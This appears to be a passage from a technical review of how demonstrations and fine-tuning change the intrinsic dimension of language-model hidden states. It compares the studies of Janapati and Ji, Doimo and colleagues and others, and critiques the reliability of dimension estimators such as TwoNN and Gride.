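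The dimension used by Xiong and colleagues describes the spread within each class and comes from a theory of linear classification, so its values are not comparable with those from Gride. The two measures may not even change in the same direction, because the dimension of the whole prompt cloud also depends on how the classes lie relative to each other. The improved separation is still compatible with the missing letter clusters in Llama-3-8B, because two classes can become easier to divide with a flat boundary while the region between them remains too crowded for the density to form two peaks.

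## Eight datasets with up to twenty demonstrations

Doimo and colleagues found that five demonstrations, the most they tested, raised the intrinsic dimension in the middle layers of Llama-3-8B. In *A Comparative Study of Learning Paradigms in Large Language Models*, Janapati and Ji (2024) tested up to twenty and found that the dimension soon stops rising. They also compared demonstrations with fine-tuning on eight datasets, including MMLU. Their results agree with those of Doimo and colleagues on the first few demonstrations but contradict them on fine-tuning.

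### Eight tasks and four models

Janapati and Ji used Llama-3-8B, Llama-2-7B, Llama-2-13B and Mistral-7B. For each dataset, they set aside 1,000 examples for training and 5,000 for validation. Each prompt cloud therefore has 5,000 last-token representations, and they estimated its dimension at every layer with TwoNN. With this many points, the random error is small. The standard error for the likelihood formula is about d/√n, which is about 0.35 for an estimate of 25. The choice of estimator matters more. When they repeated the measurements with an older estimator that uses 50 neighbours, the two sets of values correlated at only 0.7.

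The table gives the tasks and the accuracy in per cent, averaged over the four models.

| Dataset | What the model decides | Zero-shot | One-shot | Five-shot | Ten-shot | Fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 | Whether a film review is positive | 68.5 | 63.3 | 80.7 | 83.2 | 94.4 |
| CoLA | Whether a sentence is grammatical | 72.0 | 72.3 | 74.6 | 74.2 | 75.0 |
| QNLI | Whether a sentence answers a question | 51.7 | 51.3 | 59.0 | 58.5 | 76.1 |
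| QQP | Whether two questions mean the same | 41.7 | 46.2 | 50.8 | 51.9 | 70.7 |
| MNLI | Whether one sentence implies another, contradicts it or does neither | 37.4 | 36.7 | 41.4 | 43.1 | 67.6 |
| AG News | The topic of a news item | 63.8 | 57.3 | 77.2 | 80.9 | 88.1 |
| CommonsenseQA | The answer to a question about everyday knowledge | 19.9 | 37.5 | 47.0 | 49.2 | 50.0 |
| MMLU | The answer to an exam question | 44.9 | 48.8 | 52.4 | 53.1 | 54.2 |

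Without demonstrations, the models do about as well as random guessing, or worse, on QNLI and QQP, which have two possible answers, and on CommonsenseQA, where the score is 19.9%. On these datasets, the zero-shot prompt cloud shows the geometry of a model that has not identified the task. A rise in dimension after the first demonstrations may partly reflect the model starting to do the task.

### The area under the ID profile

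Janapati and Ji reduce each ID profile to a single number, which they call the normalized area under the curve. For a model with L layers it is

area = (1/L) × [½(ID₁ + ID₂) + ½(ID₂ + ID₃) + … + ½(ID_{L−1} + ID_L)].

Suppose a model has three layers with dimensions of 10, 20 and 12. The first two average 15 and the last two average 16. Adding these averages and dividing by 3 gives an area of 10.3, while the plain average of the three dimensions is 14. The area is lower mainly because three layers have only two gaps between them, but the formula divides by three. In a 32-layer model this lowers the area by only about 3%, so the area is close to the average dimension over all layers.

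The area doesn't show where in the network the dimension is high. A model whose dimension falls steadily from 20 to 15 to 12 also has an area of 10.3, although its profile has no hump. Opposite changes in the middle and late layers, like those Doimo and colleagues found, partly cancel out in the area.

### From zero to twenty demonstrations

Janapati and Ji varied the number of demonstrations, k, on two of the models, Llama-3-8B and Llama-2-13B, and three of the datasets, CommonsenseQA, MMLU and QNLI. They built 5,000 prompts for each of ten values of k: 0, 1, 2, 5, 10, 12, 14, 16, 18 and 20. They drew the demonstrations at random from the 1,000 training examples, apparently without matching subjects on MMLU, so a question about astronomy could follow solved questions about law and nutrition. Doimo and colleagues, by contrast, always used demonstrations from the question's own subject.

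In most cases the dimension fluctuates until the prompt contains about five to ten demonstrations, then levels off or declines steadily. In Llama-3-8B on MMLU, the area peaks at five demonstrations. Judging by the plot scales in Janapati and Ji, it rises from about 18 to about 28, and the dimension at single layers is mostly between 15 and 30. Accuracy in the same experiment rises until about five demonstrations and then levels off. The profiles have similar shapes for all values of k from two upwards, so most of the change in shape comes with the first two demonstrations.

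Shared text, which complicates the MMLU clusters, could also explain the plateau. With twenty demonstrations from a pool of 1,000, two prompts share only 20 × 20/1,000 = 0.4 demonstrations on average. But TwoNN depends on each prompt's two nearest neighbours, which may well be the prompts with unusually large overlaps. About 30 of the other 4,999 prompts can be expected to share at least three demonstrations with any given prompt, compared with fewer than one when each prompt has five demonstrations. The overlaps could therefore distort the estimate as k grows.

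Janapati and Ji suspected this and ran a control in which no two prompts shared a demonstration. The dimension again rose and then levelled off, so reusing demonstrations probably doesn't cause the plateau. Their text lists the datasets for this control as CommonsenseQA, QNLI and AG News, but their appendix figures show AG News, QNLI and QQP. The appendix is more plausible because, if the control kept 5,000 prompts and went up to twenty demonstrations, it needed 100,000 different examples. AG News, QNLI and QQP each have more than that, while CommonsenseQA has only about 12,000 questions.

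If the appendix is right, only QNLI appears in both the main experiment and the control. MMLU, which Janapati and Ji use to illustrate their findings, is too small for the control, with about 14,000 test questions. The argument that shared text doesn't explain the MMLU results therefore depends on the other datasets behaving alike.

### Dimension as a guide to the number of demonstrations

In five of the six experiments, the value of k with the largest area also gave peak or near-peak accuracy. Janapati and Ji therefore suggest that this maximum could help users choose the number of demonstrations. A user would raise k until the dimension stopped rising. This could keep prompts considerably shorter, since a prompt with twenty demonstrations is about three and a half times as long as one with five.

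Six experiments are very few, and they are not independent, because they combine two models with the same three datasets. "Near-peak" is also an easy target when accuracy levels off. Suppose that accuracy is close to its peak at all seven tested values from five upwards. Picking one of the ten values at random would then succeed with probability 0.7, and would succeed in at least five of six experiments with probability

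6 × 0.7⁵ × 0.3 + 0.7⁶ = 0.42.

A fixed rule such as "use ten demonstrations" would probably have worked just as well. Between five and ten demonstrations, average accuracy changes by 2.2 points on CommonsenseQA, 0.7 on MMLU and −0.5 on QNLI. To add something, the dimension would have to predict the best number of demonstrations better than a fixed rule does, on tasks where that number varies widely.

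Some tasks benefit from far more than twenty demonstrations. *AdapShot* (2026) reviews research in which Agarwal and colleagues found substantial gains from hundreds of examples, and Bertsch and colleagues found that accuracy keeps rising, especially on tasks with many possible labels. Zou and colleagues distinguish tasks where the model can rely on demonstrations similar to the query from tasks where it has to learn from all of them. Models handled 64,000 tokens of demonstrations on the first kind, but some became less accurate at 16,000 tokens on the second. A dimension that peaked at five or ten demonstrations would be a poor guide on tasks where accuracy keeps rising with hundreds of demonstrations. The dimension might peak later on such tasks, but Janapati and Ji tested no more than twenty.

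The method's practical use would also be narrow. Its main advantage over measuring accuracy is that it doesn't require labelled queries. But anyone who uses demonstrations already has some labelled examples, and 500 are enough to measure accuracy with a standard error of about two points. Measuring the dimension would be most useful to someone with thousands of unlabelled queries and only a handful of labelled ones.

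### Why the rise might end

Janapati and Ji tentatively suggest that more demonstrations let the model identify the task more precisely, which makes its representations of different inputs more similar. They cite a theory by Xie and colleagues that treats in-context learning as inference about a hidden concept. In this theory, each demonstration is evidence about which concept the prompt comes from, so the model becomes more certain as demonstrations accumulate.

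However, greater similarity between prompts does not by itself lower the intrinsic dimension. If every distance in the cloud were halved, the ratio r₂/r₁ would stay the same, and so would the TwoNN estimate. The explanation works only if the prompts stop differing in some directions but still differ in others. One could check this by measuring the intrinsic dimension, the average distance between prompts, and the variance along each principal component at every value of k.

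A second difficulty is that the explanation accounts for the plateau but not the rise before it. The first demonstrations presumably give more information about the task than the fifteenth, so they should have the strongest effect, yet they raise the dimension.

Differences in the demonstrations between prompts may explain both the rise and the fall in dimension. Each prompt has its own random demonstrations, which affect the final vector and add variation unrelated to the query. If the model roughly averages over the demonstrations, this extra variance is zero without demonstrations, largest with one, and a twentieth of that with twenty. The dimension would then rise and fall even if the model learned nothing about the task. This explanation is at best partial, because it predicts a peak at one demonstration instead of five. The results of Doimo and colleagues also suggest that it is incomplete,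 since the dimension in the middle layers rose even though all five-shot prompts on a subject shared the same demonstrations.

The control with unshared demonstrations doesn't test this account, because it makes the prompts more varied. A better test would put the same k demonstrations before all 5,000 queries and repeat this for several sets of demonstrations. If the rise disappeared, it would have come from the variety of the demonstrations, but if it remained, that would mean the demonstrations change how the model represents the queries.

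Another test would be to repeat the measurements with random labels. Min, Lyu and colleagues (2022), in *Rethinking the Role of Demonstrations*, found that randomly replacing the labels in the demonstrations barely lowered accuracy in 12 models, including GPT-3. They concluded that demonstrations help mainly by showing the possible labels, the kind of text to expect and the format of the prompt. If the dimension followed the same curve with random labels, the plateau could not depend on the model learning which inputs go with which labels. Replacing the demonstrations with unrelated text of the same length would separate the effect of the examples from that of a longer prompt.

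*Few-Shot Demonstrations Elicit the Use of In-Context World Representations in LLMs* (2026) supports the idea that representations stabilize as demonstrations accumulate, although it doesn't measure intrinsic dimension. It trains probes, which are simple classifiers, to recover a graph from the hidden states of prompts that contain random walks on it. Probes trained on few-shot prompts fail on zero-shot prompts, and they perform worse the more the training and test prompts differ in number of demonstrations. The directions that encode the graph therefore change with the number of demonstrations, even for the same query. The change is largest between zero-shot and few-shot prompts, and the representations then gradually converge.

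This pattern is consistent with an intrinsic dimension that changes most with the first few demonstrations. It doesn't show that different queries become more alike, because a probe could fail if demonstrations moved every point by the same amount in the same direction. That shift would leave the distances between points unchanged, and therefore the intrinsic dimension too.

### Fine-tuning on 1,000 examples

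Janapati and Ji compared in-context learning with fine-tuning on all four models and all eight datasets. For fine-tuning, they trained rank-64 LoRA corrections to the attention matrices of every layer for four epochs, or passes through the 1,000 training examples. For in-context learning, they used zero, one, two, five and ten demonstrations.

With five or more demonstrations, the dimension was higher than after fine-tuning in every model and dataset and, according to Janapati and Ji, across all layers. Fine-tuning left the dimension close to its zero-shot value. Doimo and colleagues found the opposite order in the middle layers of Llama-3-8B, where the dimension was higher after fine-tuning than with demonstrations.

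The higher dimension does not go with better accuracy. On MNLI, fine-tuned models are right 67.6% of the time, compared with 43.1% for models with ten demonstrations. Fine-tuning also leads by 17 to 19 points on QNLI and QQP, and by 11 points on SST-2. On CoLA, CommonsenseQA and MMLU, the two methods are within about one point of each other, yet their dimensions still differ. Any link between dimension and accuracy as the number of demonstrations grows therefore does not hold between the two methods.

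CoLA is the least informative of these datasets. Most of its sentences are grammatical, so always giving the same answer is 70% accurate, according to Joshi and colleagues. Even the fine-tuned models gain only five points over that baseline. The other datasets are stronger evidence. On MNLI, the fine-tuned models have clearly learned the task, but the dimension of their prompt cloud is no higher.

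Janapati and Ji also report that the four models have similar areas with five demonstrations, although Llama-2-13B uses vectors with 5,120 entries and the others use 4,096. They take this as a sign that different models represent a dataset with similar complexity. The evidence is weak, because the areas differ by up to 20 and the largest area for Llama-3-8B on MMLU is only about 28.

### Fifteen epochs of training

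The low dimension after fine-tuning depends partly on when training stops. In a separate experiment, Janapati and Ji trained Llama-3-8B and Llama-2-13B on each dataset for 15 epochs and measured the dimension after every epoch, or about every 62 updates to the weights. The dimension sometimes fell at first but generally rose later. It changed most in the later layers, even though every layer had LoRA corrections of the same size.

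The results for Llama-3-8B on MMLU suggest that the later rise in area may reflect memorisation. Accuracy improves steadily on the training examples but levels off on the validation examples, so the model is increasingly memorising its training set. The area rises throughout for both sets. The scale of the plot in Janapati and Ji ends at 24, so the area appears to stay below the value of about 28 for five demonstrations, even after 15 epochs. Janapati and Ji stopped training after four epochs in their comparison with in-context learning because longer training tended to overfit.

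Studies disagree on how the dimension changes as performance improves during training. According to Janapati and Ji, Yin and colleagues found that the dimension rises with validation performance on question-answering datasets and proposed using it to choose when to stop training. Janapati and Ji did not find this in general. When they trained Llama-3-8B on CommonsenseQA, large gains in validation accuracy sometimes coincided with a lower dimension. In *Less Is More*, Ruppik and colleagues (2025) found that a drop in the average local dimension, estimated separately around each point, tends to accompany and predict better performance.

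The effect also depends on the text used for the measurement. In one experiment, Ruppik and colleagues fine-tuned RoBERTa, an older language model, on Reddit posts. The dimension changed markedly for Reddit text but hardly at all for two other corpora. Janapati and Ji found that the area changed together for training and validation examples, but both came from the same dataset. Fine-tuning may therefore change the dimension for one type of text but not for others.

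Published models also show no consistent change in dimension after further training. Joshi and colleagues list last-layer dimensions for several models in two versions, one trained only to predict text and one trained further to follow instructions or hold a conversation. On all nine datasets in their tables, the version with further training has a lower dimension for Llama-3-8B but a higher one for Llama-2-7B. This training was much broader than fine-tuning on a single task, but the contrast makes it unlikely that fine-tuning has one typical effect on intrinsic dimension.

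### Last-layer dimension in multiple-choice questions

Joshi and colleagues also varied the number of demonstrations, but found that the dimension decreased with more demonstrations, whereas Janapati and Ji found that it increased. Their 28 models range from a version of Pythia with 14 million parameters to Llama-2-13B, and include GPT-2, Phi, Gemma and Mistral. The questions cover news topics, grammar, sentiment, exam subjects and cause and effect. Joshi and colleagues estimated the dimension with TwoNN, an older method that uses 12 to 24 neighbours, and Gride, which they used to compare the 40th neighbour with the 20th. All three methods gave similar profiles, and the main results come from Gride. Some datasets are small. SST-2 provides only 872 prompts, so a point's 40 nearest neighbours make up almost 5% of the cloud, which makes the assumption of constant density harder to defend.

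The last layer's dimension tends to fall as the prompt includes more demonstrations. Joshi and colleagues also tested Pythia models of 410 million to 6.9 billion parameters on simple arithmetic questions, such as "What is 23 plus 18?", with up to 50 demonstrations. More demonstrations generally raised accuracy and lowered the last-layer dimension, especially in the larger models, though the 2.8-billion-parameter model was an exception. In the smaller models, accuracy fell again after a certain number of demonstrations.

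A higher dimension over most layers is compatible with a lower one in the output of the last layer's feed-forward step. Janapati and Ji's area covers the whole network, while this result concerns only that output, which is the last update to the residual stream. The dimension of the update can fall without a fall in the dimension of the stream itself.

Part of the conflict remains. Janapati and Ji report a higher dimension in all layers with five or more demonstrations than with none. Doimo and colleagues measured the residual stream and found that five demonstrations lower the dimension near the output. Both studies include Llama-3-8B with five demonstrations on MMLU, so a difference in models or tasks cannot explain the disagreement.

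Whether a hump appears depends on the dataset. In Janapati and Ji's study, the dimension on AG News rises and then falls in every model, with demonstrations or fine-tuning. On QQP, they saw no consistent hump with zero or one demonstration or after fine-tuning. Joshi and colleagues report that a hump appears in the feed-forward output only when a model clearly does better than guessing. This could explain the QQP results with zero or one demonstration, where accuracy is below 50%, but not those for the fine-tuned models, which reach 70.7%. That discrepancy probably again comes from where the dimension was measured, since the hump is less sharp in the residual stream.

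Joshi and colleagues also tested whether the last-layer dimension predicts a model's accuracy. Among six Llama models, those with a lower dimension tend to be more accurate on SST-2 (a correlation of −0.72), but on the humanities questions of MMLU the correlation is −0.02. With only six models, even −0.72 could easily arise by chance. Across all models that beat the baseline, the correlation remained strong on the two sentiment datasets and one dataset about cause and effect, but was close to zero or slightly positive on most of the others. On COPA, another test of cause and effect, Mistral-7B and the chat version of Llama-2-13B both answer about 80% of the questions correctly, but their last-layer dimensions are 27.7 and 18.8.

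## Why two studies disagree about fine-tuning, and how far dimension estimates can be trusted

On MMLU with Llama-3-8B, Doimo and colleagues found the highest intrinsic dimension after fine-tuning, with a peak of 21 compared with 16.5 for five demonstrations. Janapati and Ji used the same model and benchmark but found that five or more demonstrations gave a higher dimension than fine-tuning in every layer. They point out the contradiction but don't explain it.

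### Differences between the two designs

The studies share a model and a source of questions, but little else.

| | Doimo and colleagues | Janapati and Ji |
|---|---|---|
| Questions measured | 9,181, at most 200 per subject | 5,000 |
| Demonstrations | From the question's subject, which has only five | Random draws from 1,000 |
| Fine-tuning examples | 1,439, about 25 per subject | 1,000 from MMLU's test questions |
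| Updates to the weights | About 540 | About 250 |
| Learning rate (size of each update) | 0.0002 | 0.0001 |
| Vectors | After normalisation | Not specified |
| Estimator | Gride, k = 16 | TwoNN |
| Main comparison | Peak layer | Area under the ID profile |

Neither study isolated the effect of any of these differences on the disagreement, so the explanations below are hypotheses. Some direct evidence exists only for training length, which Janapati and Ji varied.

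Comparing peaks rather than areas could by itself reverse the order. Suppose the fine-tuned model's dimension is 4.5 higher than the five-shot model's in six middle layers, but lower by a little more than 1, on average, in the other 26. The five-shot profile then has the larger area. This would fit Doimo and colleagues' remark that late layers have a lower dimension when the clusters match the answers. But it can't be the whole explanation, since Janapati and Ji report that the dimension is higher with demonstrations in the middle layers too.

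The pool of demonstrations is a more promising explanation for the disagreement. Doimo and colleagues use the same demonstrations in all five-shot prompts on a subject, while Janapati and Ji use a different set in nearly every prompt, which adds variation unrelated to the query. This variation should raise the five-shot dimension without affecting the fine-tuned models, which received zero-shot prompts in both studies. The sizes of the increases also fit this explanation, since five demonstrations raised the peak by 2.5 in Doimo and colleagues' study and the area by roughly 10 in Janapati and Ji's.

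The difference in estimators probably shifts the results in the same direction. TwoNN uses the two closest neighbours, so it picks up small variations, such as those from differently worded demonstrations, that Gride at k = 16 may miss. However, changing the estimator can reverse the order of the two conditions only if it affects them differently. The change also doesn't explain why Janapati and Ji's values are so high. When Doimo and colleagues varied k for Llama-3-8B, the estimate rose at first, levelled off between k = 8 and k = 16, and then fell, so TwoNN would probably have given lower values than Gride on their vectors.

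Doimo and colleagues also used about twice as many updates and twice the learning rate. This should raise their fine-tuned dimension, since the dimension generally rises with further training. It may not be enough to reverse the order, because even Janapati and Ji's 15-epoch run, with about 940 updates, appears to have left the area on MMLU below its five-shot value. The effect of the training content is harder to predict. Doimo and colleagues spread their examples evenly over the subjects, but if Janapati and Ji drew theirs at random, about 11% would come from the largest subject.

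Normalisation could shift the results in either direction. In Llama models, it rescales each vector to a standard length and then multiplies every coordinate by a learned factor. Removing differences in length takes away at most one dimension, but it can change which points are neighbours. In *Interpretable intrinsic dimension estimation through componentwise calibration of distance and angle*, Huang, Chen and Chung (2026) generated points with 70 true dimensions and very different lengths. An established estimator returned 22.8 for these points, and 71.9 after they divided out the lengths. That estimator uses angles between neighbours as well as distances, and the angles caused most of the error, so TwoNN and Gride, which use only distances, may be less sensitive to uneven lengths. If Janapati and Ji used unnormalised vectors, which standard software usually returns, their estimates would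 be too low in whichever condition had the more uneven lengths.

One experiment could test all of these explanations. It would run Llama-3-8B on the same questions four times, once with five demonstrations from each of the two pools and once after each of the two fine-tuning procedures. Saving every layer's vectors before and after normalisation would let researchers apply both estimators to both versions. That gives 2 × 2 × 2 × 2 = 16 comparisons between demonstrations and fine-tuning at every layer. If the ranking of demonstrations and fine-tuning reversed whenever the pool changed and stayed the same otherwise, the pool would be the cause.

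### Too few points for the dimension

Both studies also use estimators that underestimate the dimension when it is high. TwoNN assumes that a point's nearest neighbours are close enough for the density around it to be constant. In high dimensions, any realistic sample has too few points for neighbours to be that close.

Suppose 5,000 points fill a ball of radius 1 evenly in d dimensions. A smaller ball of radius r around the centre contains a share rᵈ of them, so it contains one point on average when

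r = 5,000^(−1/d).

In two dimensions this radius is 0.014, so the nearest neighbour is close. The radius grows to 0.43 in 10 dimensions, 0.65 in 20 and 0.84 in 50. A radius of 0.1 requires 10ᵈ points in d dimensions, which is 100 points in two dimensions but 10²⁰ in 20.

Most points in a high-dimensional ball also lie near its surface, so a neighbourhood this large extends past the edge of the cloud, where there are no points. The number of neighbours then grows more slowly with distance than rᵈ. As a result, r₂/r₁, the ratio of the distances to the second and first neighbours, is larger than the theory predicts, and the estimated dimension is too low.

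Schulte and Rügamer (2026), in *Rethinking Intrinsic Dimension Estimation in Neural Representations*, measured this error with 5,000 points, the same number that Janapati and Ji used. They drew 20 samples from balls of each dimension and applied TwoNN and an older maximum-likelihood estimator. Both underestimated the dimension by more as it grew, and changing the number of neighbours in the older estimator didn't remove the error. For a ball with 50 true dimensions, the size of the surrounding space hardly affected the estimates, so the 4,096 coordinates of a Llama vector are not the problem in themselves.

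The error depends on how the points are arranged as well as on the true dimension, so the condition with the higher dimension may not get the higher estimate. If the error depended only on the true dimension, the order would be preserved. Doimo and colleagues have about 161 questions per subject. If their five-shot prompts still form separate subject clusters at the peak layer, the 32 neighbours that Gride uses make up about a fifth of a cluster. With 161 points spread evenly over a ball in 16.5 dimensions, a sphere around the centre must reach 91% of the radius to contain 32 of them. With all 9,181 points in a single ball, it must reach only 71%. Separate clusters would therefore put the five-shot estimate further below its true value than the fine-tuned one, which favours the order that Doimo and colleagues found.

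### The choice of neighbourhood size

A cloud of points can also have different dimensions at different distances, so two different estimates can both be correct. For example, the points for a set of prompts might vary widely in 10 directions and only slightly in 40 others. While neighbouring points are farther apart than the width of the cloud in those 40 directions, the estimate stays near 10. Adding points brings neighbours closer together, and the estimate climbs towards 50.

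Measurement noise acts like the 40 slight directions, and Huang and colleagues measured how much Gride reduces the resulting error by using more distant neighbours. They used 24 artificial shapes, with noise equal to 40% of the typical spacing between neighbours. Replacing a ratio based on the first neighbour with Gride's ratio reduced the average error from 27.7% to 17.6%.

Noise is hard to define in a prompt cloud. The wording of randomly chosen demonstrations is noise to someone studying how the model represents the query, but it is also a real difference between the prompts. A careful study therefore reports estimates over a range of neighbourhood sizes. *What Makes Linguistic Representations Good Models of High-Level Visual Perception* (2026) does this for the layers of language models, using 12 sizes, each double the previous one. A careful study also varies the number of points, because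 removing points increases the distance between neighbours. In *Weight-Space Physics* (2026), a study of neural networks for particle physics, the TwoNN estimate did not stabilise as the sample size changed, so the researchers dropped it.

A dimension estimator that is accurate on artificial shapes may not be accurate on hidden states. *Why We Need New Benchmarks for Local Intrinsic Dimension Estimation* (Tempczyk et al., 2026) reports that accuracy on simple shapes does not carry over to other kinds of data, and that leading methods fail on harder tests designed to expose their weaknesses.

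### What a correlation of 0.7 can show

Janapati and Ji's correlation of 0.7 is between TwoNN and the maximum-likelihood estimator of Levina and Bickel with k = 50 neighbours. For a point x whose i-th neighbour is at distance Tᵢ, that estimator is

d̂(x) = (k − 1) / [log(T_k/T₁) + log(T_k/T₂) + … + log(T_k/T_{k−1})],

and the final estimate averages over all points. With k = 2, only log(T₂/T₁) remains, the same quantity that TwoNN uses.

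The correlation of 0.7 means that clouds with a high TwoNN estimate also tend to have a high estimate from the other method. This agreement is useful because the two methods use neighbourhoods of very different sizes. But it leaves about half the variance unexplained, since 0.7² is 0.49. If the TwoNN estimates had a standard deviation of 5, predicting them from the other method's estimates would typically give an error of about 3.6 dimensions (5 × √0.51). That is almost as large as the gap of 4.5 between fine-tuning and five demonstrations in Doimo and colleagues' study.

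A correlation between the two estimators also can't show that either is accurate, because doubling every value from one would leave the correlation unchanged. Both methods give estimates that are too low in high dimensions.

Most importantly, Janapati and Ji pooled every layer, dataset, model and learning method. Dimension varies a lot between layers and between datasets, so the two estimators could correlate mostly because they agree on those differences. They could still disagree on whether demonstrations or fine-tuning give the higher dimension. A more useful check would be to calculate the difference between demonstrations and fine-tuning at each layer with both estimators, and see whether the signs match.

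### Can a layer raise the true dimension?

Schulte and Rügamer make a more fundamental objection in a paper at the statistics conference AISTATS. They argue that the estimates don't follow the true dimension even in relative terms, because the true dimension cannot rise from one layer to the next.

Their argument uses the pointwise dimension, which is what TwoNN, Gride and the maximum-likelihood estimator all aim to measure. Let μ(x, r) be the share of the cloud within distance r of a point x. The pointwise dimension at x is the limit of

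log μ(x, r) / log r

as r goes to zero. On a flat sheet, the share shrinks in proportion to r², so the limit is 2.

Now let a layer f move every point x to f(x), and suppose it never stretches a distance by more than a fixed factor L. Mathematicians call such a function Lipschitz. Every point within r/L of x then ends up within r of f(x), so the share near f(x) is at least μ(x, r/L). If μ(x, r) is c·rᵈ for small r, the share near f(x) is at least c·(r/L)ᵈ. Dividing the logarithm of this bound by log r gives

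d + (log c − d log L) / log r,

which tends to d, because log r goes to minus infinity. For small r, log r is negative, so a larger share means a smaller ratio. The dimension at f(x) is therefore at most d. A layer can bend a sheet or flatten it into a line, but it can't turn it into a solid block.

Most components of a neural network are Lipschitz, including multiplication by a weight matrix, the usual activation functions, residual additions and normalisation. Standard self-attention is Lipschitz only when its inputs stay within a bounded region. Schulte and Rügamer conclude that the true dimension cannot increase with depth, so the rising part of the ID profile cannot reflect an increase in the true dimension.

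They confirmed that estimates rise in several kinds of model. For image classifiers from the AlexNet, VGG and ResNet families, they applied TwoNN to photographs from ImageNet, a large labelled collection. The estimates rose even within a single class of images, so a mixture of separate clouds doesn't explain the increase. They also ran 10,000 prompts from Wikipedia through the language models Llama-3.1-8B, Mistral-7B and Pythia-6.9B, and applied Gride to the last-token vectors at six neighbourhood sizes. The estimates rose again, especially in the early layers.

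The contradiction is convincing for the image classifiers, where each point contains the output of an entire layer. It is weaker for prompt clouds, because a last-token vector also depends on other tokens' vectors in the layer below. For example, in a set of two-token prompts, the first token might have a vector x that varies between prompts, while the second always has the vector c. A layer that adds the first vector to the second turns the pair (x, c) into (x, c + x). The dimension of the set of pairs stays the same, as the theorem requires, but the last-token cloud grows from a single point into a shifted copy of the cloud of x.

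The theorem applies to the vectors of all the tokens together, but the dimension of the last-token cloud can rise as attention brings in information from other positions. This happens with multiple-choice prompts that all end in the same colon. A rising ID profile in a language model is therefore not in itself an error, although Schulte and Rügamer treat it as one.

Their second argument applies only to text. A vocabulary is finite, so the set of possible prompts is countable, and so is the set of vectors they produce at any layer. A small enough ball around one of these vectors contains only that vector's probability, which stays fixed as the ball shrinks. The pointwise dimension is therefore exactly zero at every layer, whatever the prompts contain.

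This is correct, but it follows mostly from the definition of dimension, not from anything about the models. A sheet of paper is made of separate atoms, so its strict dimension is also zero, but two coordinates describe it well at any scale a person can see. For text, a useful estimate counts the directions that vary at a stated distance, because the number has no clear meaning without that distance.

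### Distances, lengths and entropy

The estimates still form a consistent pattern, so Schulte and Rügamer looked for its cause. In the language models they studied, the distances between neighbouring prompts grow from layer to layer. In the early layers, near and far neighbours move away from a prompt by similar amounts, which brings the ratio of their distances closer to 1.

For example, if a point's two nearest neighbours are at distances 1.0 and 1.1, the ratio is 1.1 and the estimated dimension is 1/log 1.1, or about 10.5. Adding 1 to both distances lowers the ratio to 2.1/2.0, or 1.05, and raises the estimate to about 20.5. In the later layers, farther neighbours move away slightly faster than closer ones, and the estimate falls a little.

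Schulte and Rügamer then compared three possible causes of the growing distances. The number of coordinates can't be responsible, because it stays at 4,096 throughout. The average cosine similarity between prompts, which measures how closely their vectors point in the same direction, also changes little across layers, staying around 0.2 in Llama and Mistral and around 0.8 in Pythia. The length of the vectors, however, grows with depth much as the distances do.

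Multiplying all vectors by the same factor leaves every distance ratio unchanged, so longer vectors can't fully explain the hump, and the expansion has to be uneven. Doimo and colleagues' results also suggest this, because they measured vectors after normalisation had largely equalised their lengths, and most of their models still showed a peak.

To describe the unevenness, Schulte and Rügamer use the von Neumann entropy of the prompt cloud. They subtract the average vector from all the others and find the share pᵢ of the total variance along each principal component. The entropy is

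S = −(p₁ log p₁ + p₂ log p₂ + …).

With variances of 4, 1 and 1, the shares of the total variance are 2/3, 1/6 and 1/6, and the entropy S is 0.87. The effective number of directions is e^S, or about 2.4, compared with a participation ratio of 2. S is computed over many prompts, unlike prompt entropy.

The entropy profile closely resembles the ID profile in all three language models, where both rise strongly in the early layers and fall in the later ones. The two profiles are also similar in the image models. Schulte and Rügamer suggest reading the ID profile as a sign of how evenly variance is spread over straight-line directions, rather than as the dimension of a curved surface.

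The evidence for this reading is that the plotted curves look alike, which doesn't show that one quantity determines the other. A curve that winds through 20 coordinates can have an intrinsic dimension of one and a high entropy, so no general law connects dimension and entropy. Schulte and Rügamer also used only ordinary text, without demonstrations or fine-tuned models, so we don't know whether the resemblance holds in the conditions where Doimo and colleagues disagree with Janapati and Ji.

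Defenders of the estimators don't appear to have published a direct reply. The closest is by Huang and colleagues, who cite the critique and accept that an estimator's behaviour and the true dimension are separate matters. To correct for small samples, they simulate evenly filled balls of every candidate dimension with the same number of points as the data, then choose the dimension whose simulated distances and angles match the data best. The profiles of four image classifiers still rose and fell after this correction, so the usual small-sample error is unlikely to be the only cause of the hump. The height of the hump is much less certain, since two versions of the correction differed by 100 to 214 dimensions at the peak.

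### Which claims about demonstrations survive

Errors in the dimension estimate barely affect the main clustering result of Doimo and colleagues. Their density formula uses the same estimated dimension for every point in a layer, so whichever of two points has the closer 16th neighbour is denser, whatever the estimate. The location of the local peaks and the assignment of points to them therefore don't depend on the dimension. A wrong dimension does affect the significance test, because the difference in log density between a peak and a saddle is proportional to the estimated dimension. But even when Doimo and colleagues kept every local peak, significant or not, the clusters matched the subjects far better with five demonstrations than with none.

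Janapati and Ji's curve for growing numbers of demonstrations also still holds as a description of distances. With the first few demonstrations, the distances from a prompt to its two nearest neighbours become more nearly equal, and after five to ten, their ratio stops changing or moves back. Their stronger conclusion, that in-context learning places representations on higher-dimensional manifolds, doesn't follow if the estimates mainly track the spread of variance. Schulte and Rügamer's theorem doesn't refute that conclusion, because the theorem compares layers for the same inputs rather than different prompts at the same layer.

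Dimension estimates give the weakest support to claims that a model has discarded information. Doimo and colleagues suggest that late layers need fewer features once the model begins to encode its answer. But if a cloud has three directions with a variance of 1 each, and a layer raises one of those variances to 100, the effective number of directions, calculated from the entropy, falls from 3 to about 1.1. The other two directions vary as much as before, and a later layer could still read them. To show that demonstrations make a model discard information, a study would have to identify that information and test whether it can still be recovered from the vectors.

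## How demonstrations pull prompts of one task together in letter and list tasks

Tasks that follow a simple rule make it easier to test whether demonstrations cause a model to discard information. In *From Compression to Expansion*, Jiang, Dong and colleagues (2025) used rules such as "give the next letter of the alphabet". They measured how tightly prompts of the same task cluster and how far apart different tasks are, rather than counting dimensions.

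### One query with two answers

A model should complete the prompt "a → b, b → c, c →" with "d" and the prompt "a → A, b → B, c →" with "C". Both prompts end in the same query, so only the demonstrations distinguish the tasks. Without them, the two prompts' last-token representations would be identical at every layer.

Jiang and colleagues' experiments cover five letter tasks and five list tasks.

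| Task | Example |
|---|---|
| Copy letter | a → a |
| Next letter | a → b |
| To uppercase | a → A |
| Previous letter | b → a |
| Next letter but one | a → c |
| First item of a list | [a, b, c] → a |
| Last item | [a, b, c] → c |
| Length of the list | [a, b, c] → 3 |
| First item in uppercase | [a, b, c] → A |
| Last item in uppercase | [a, b, c] → C |

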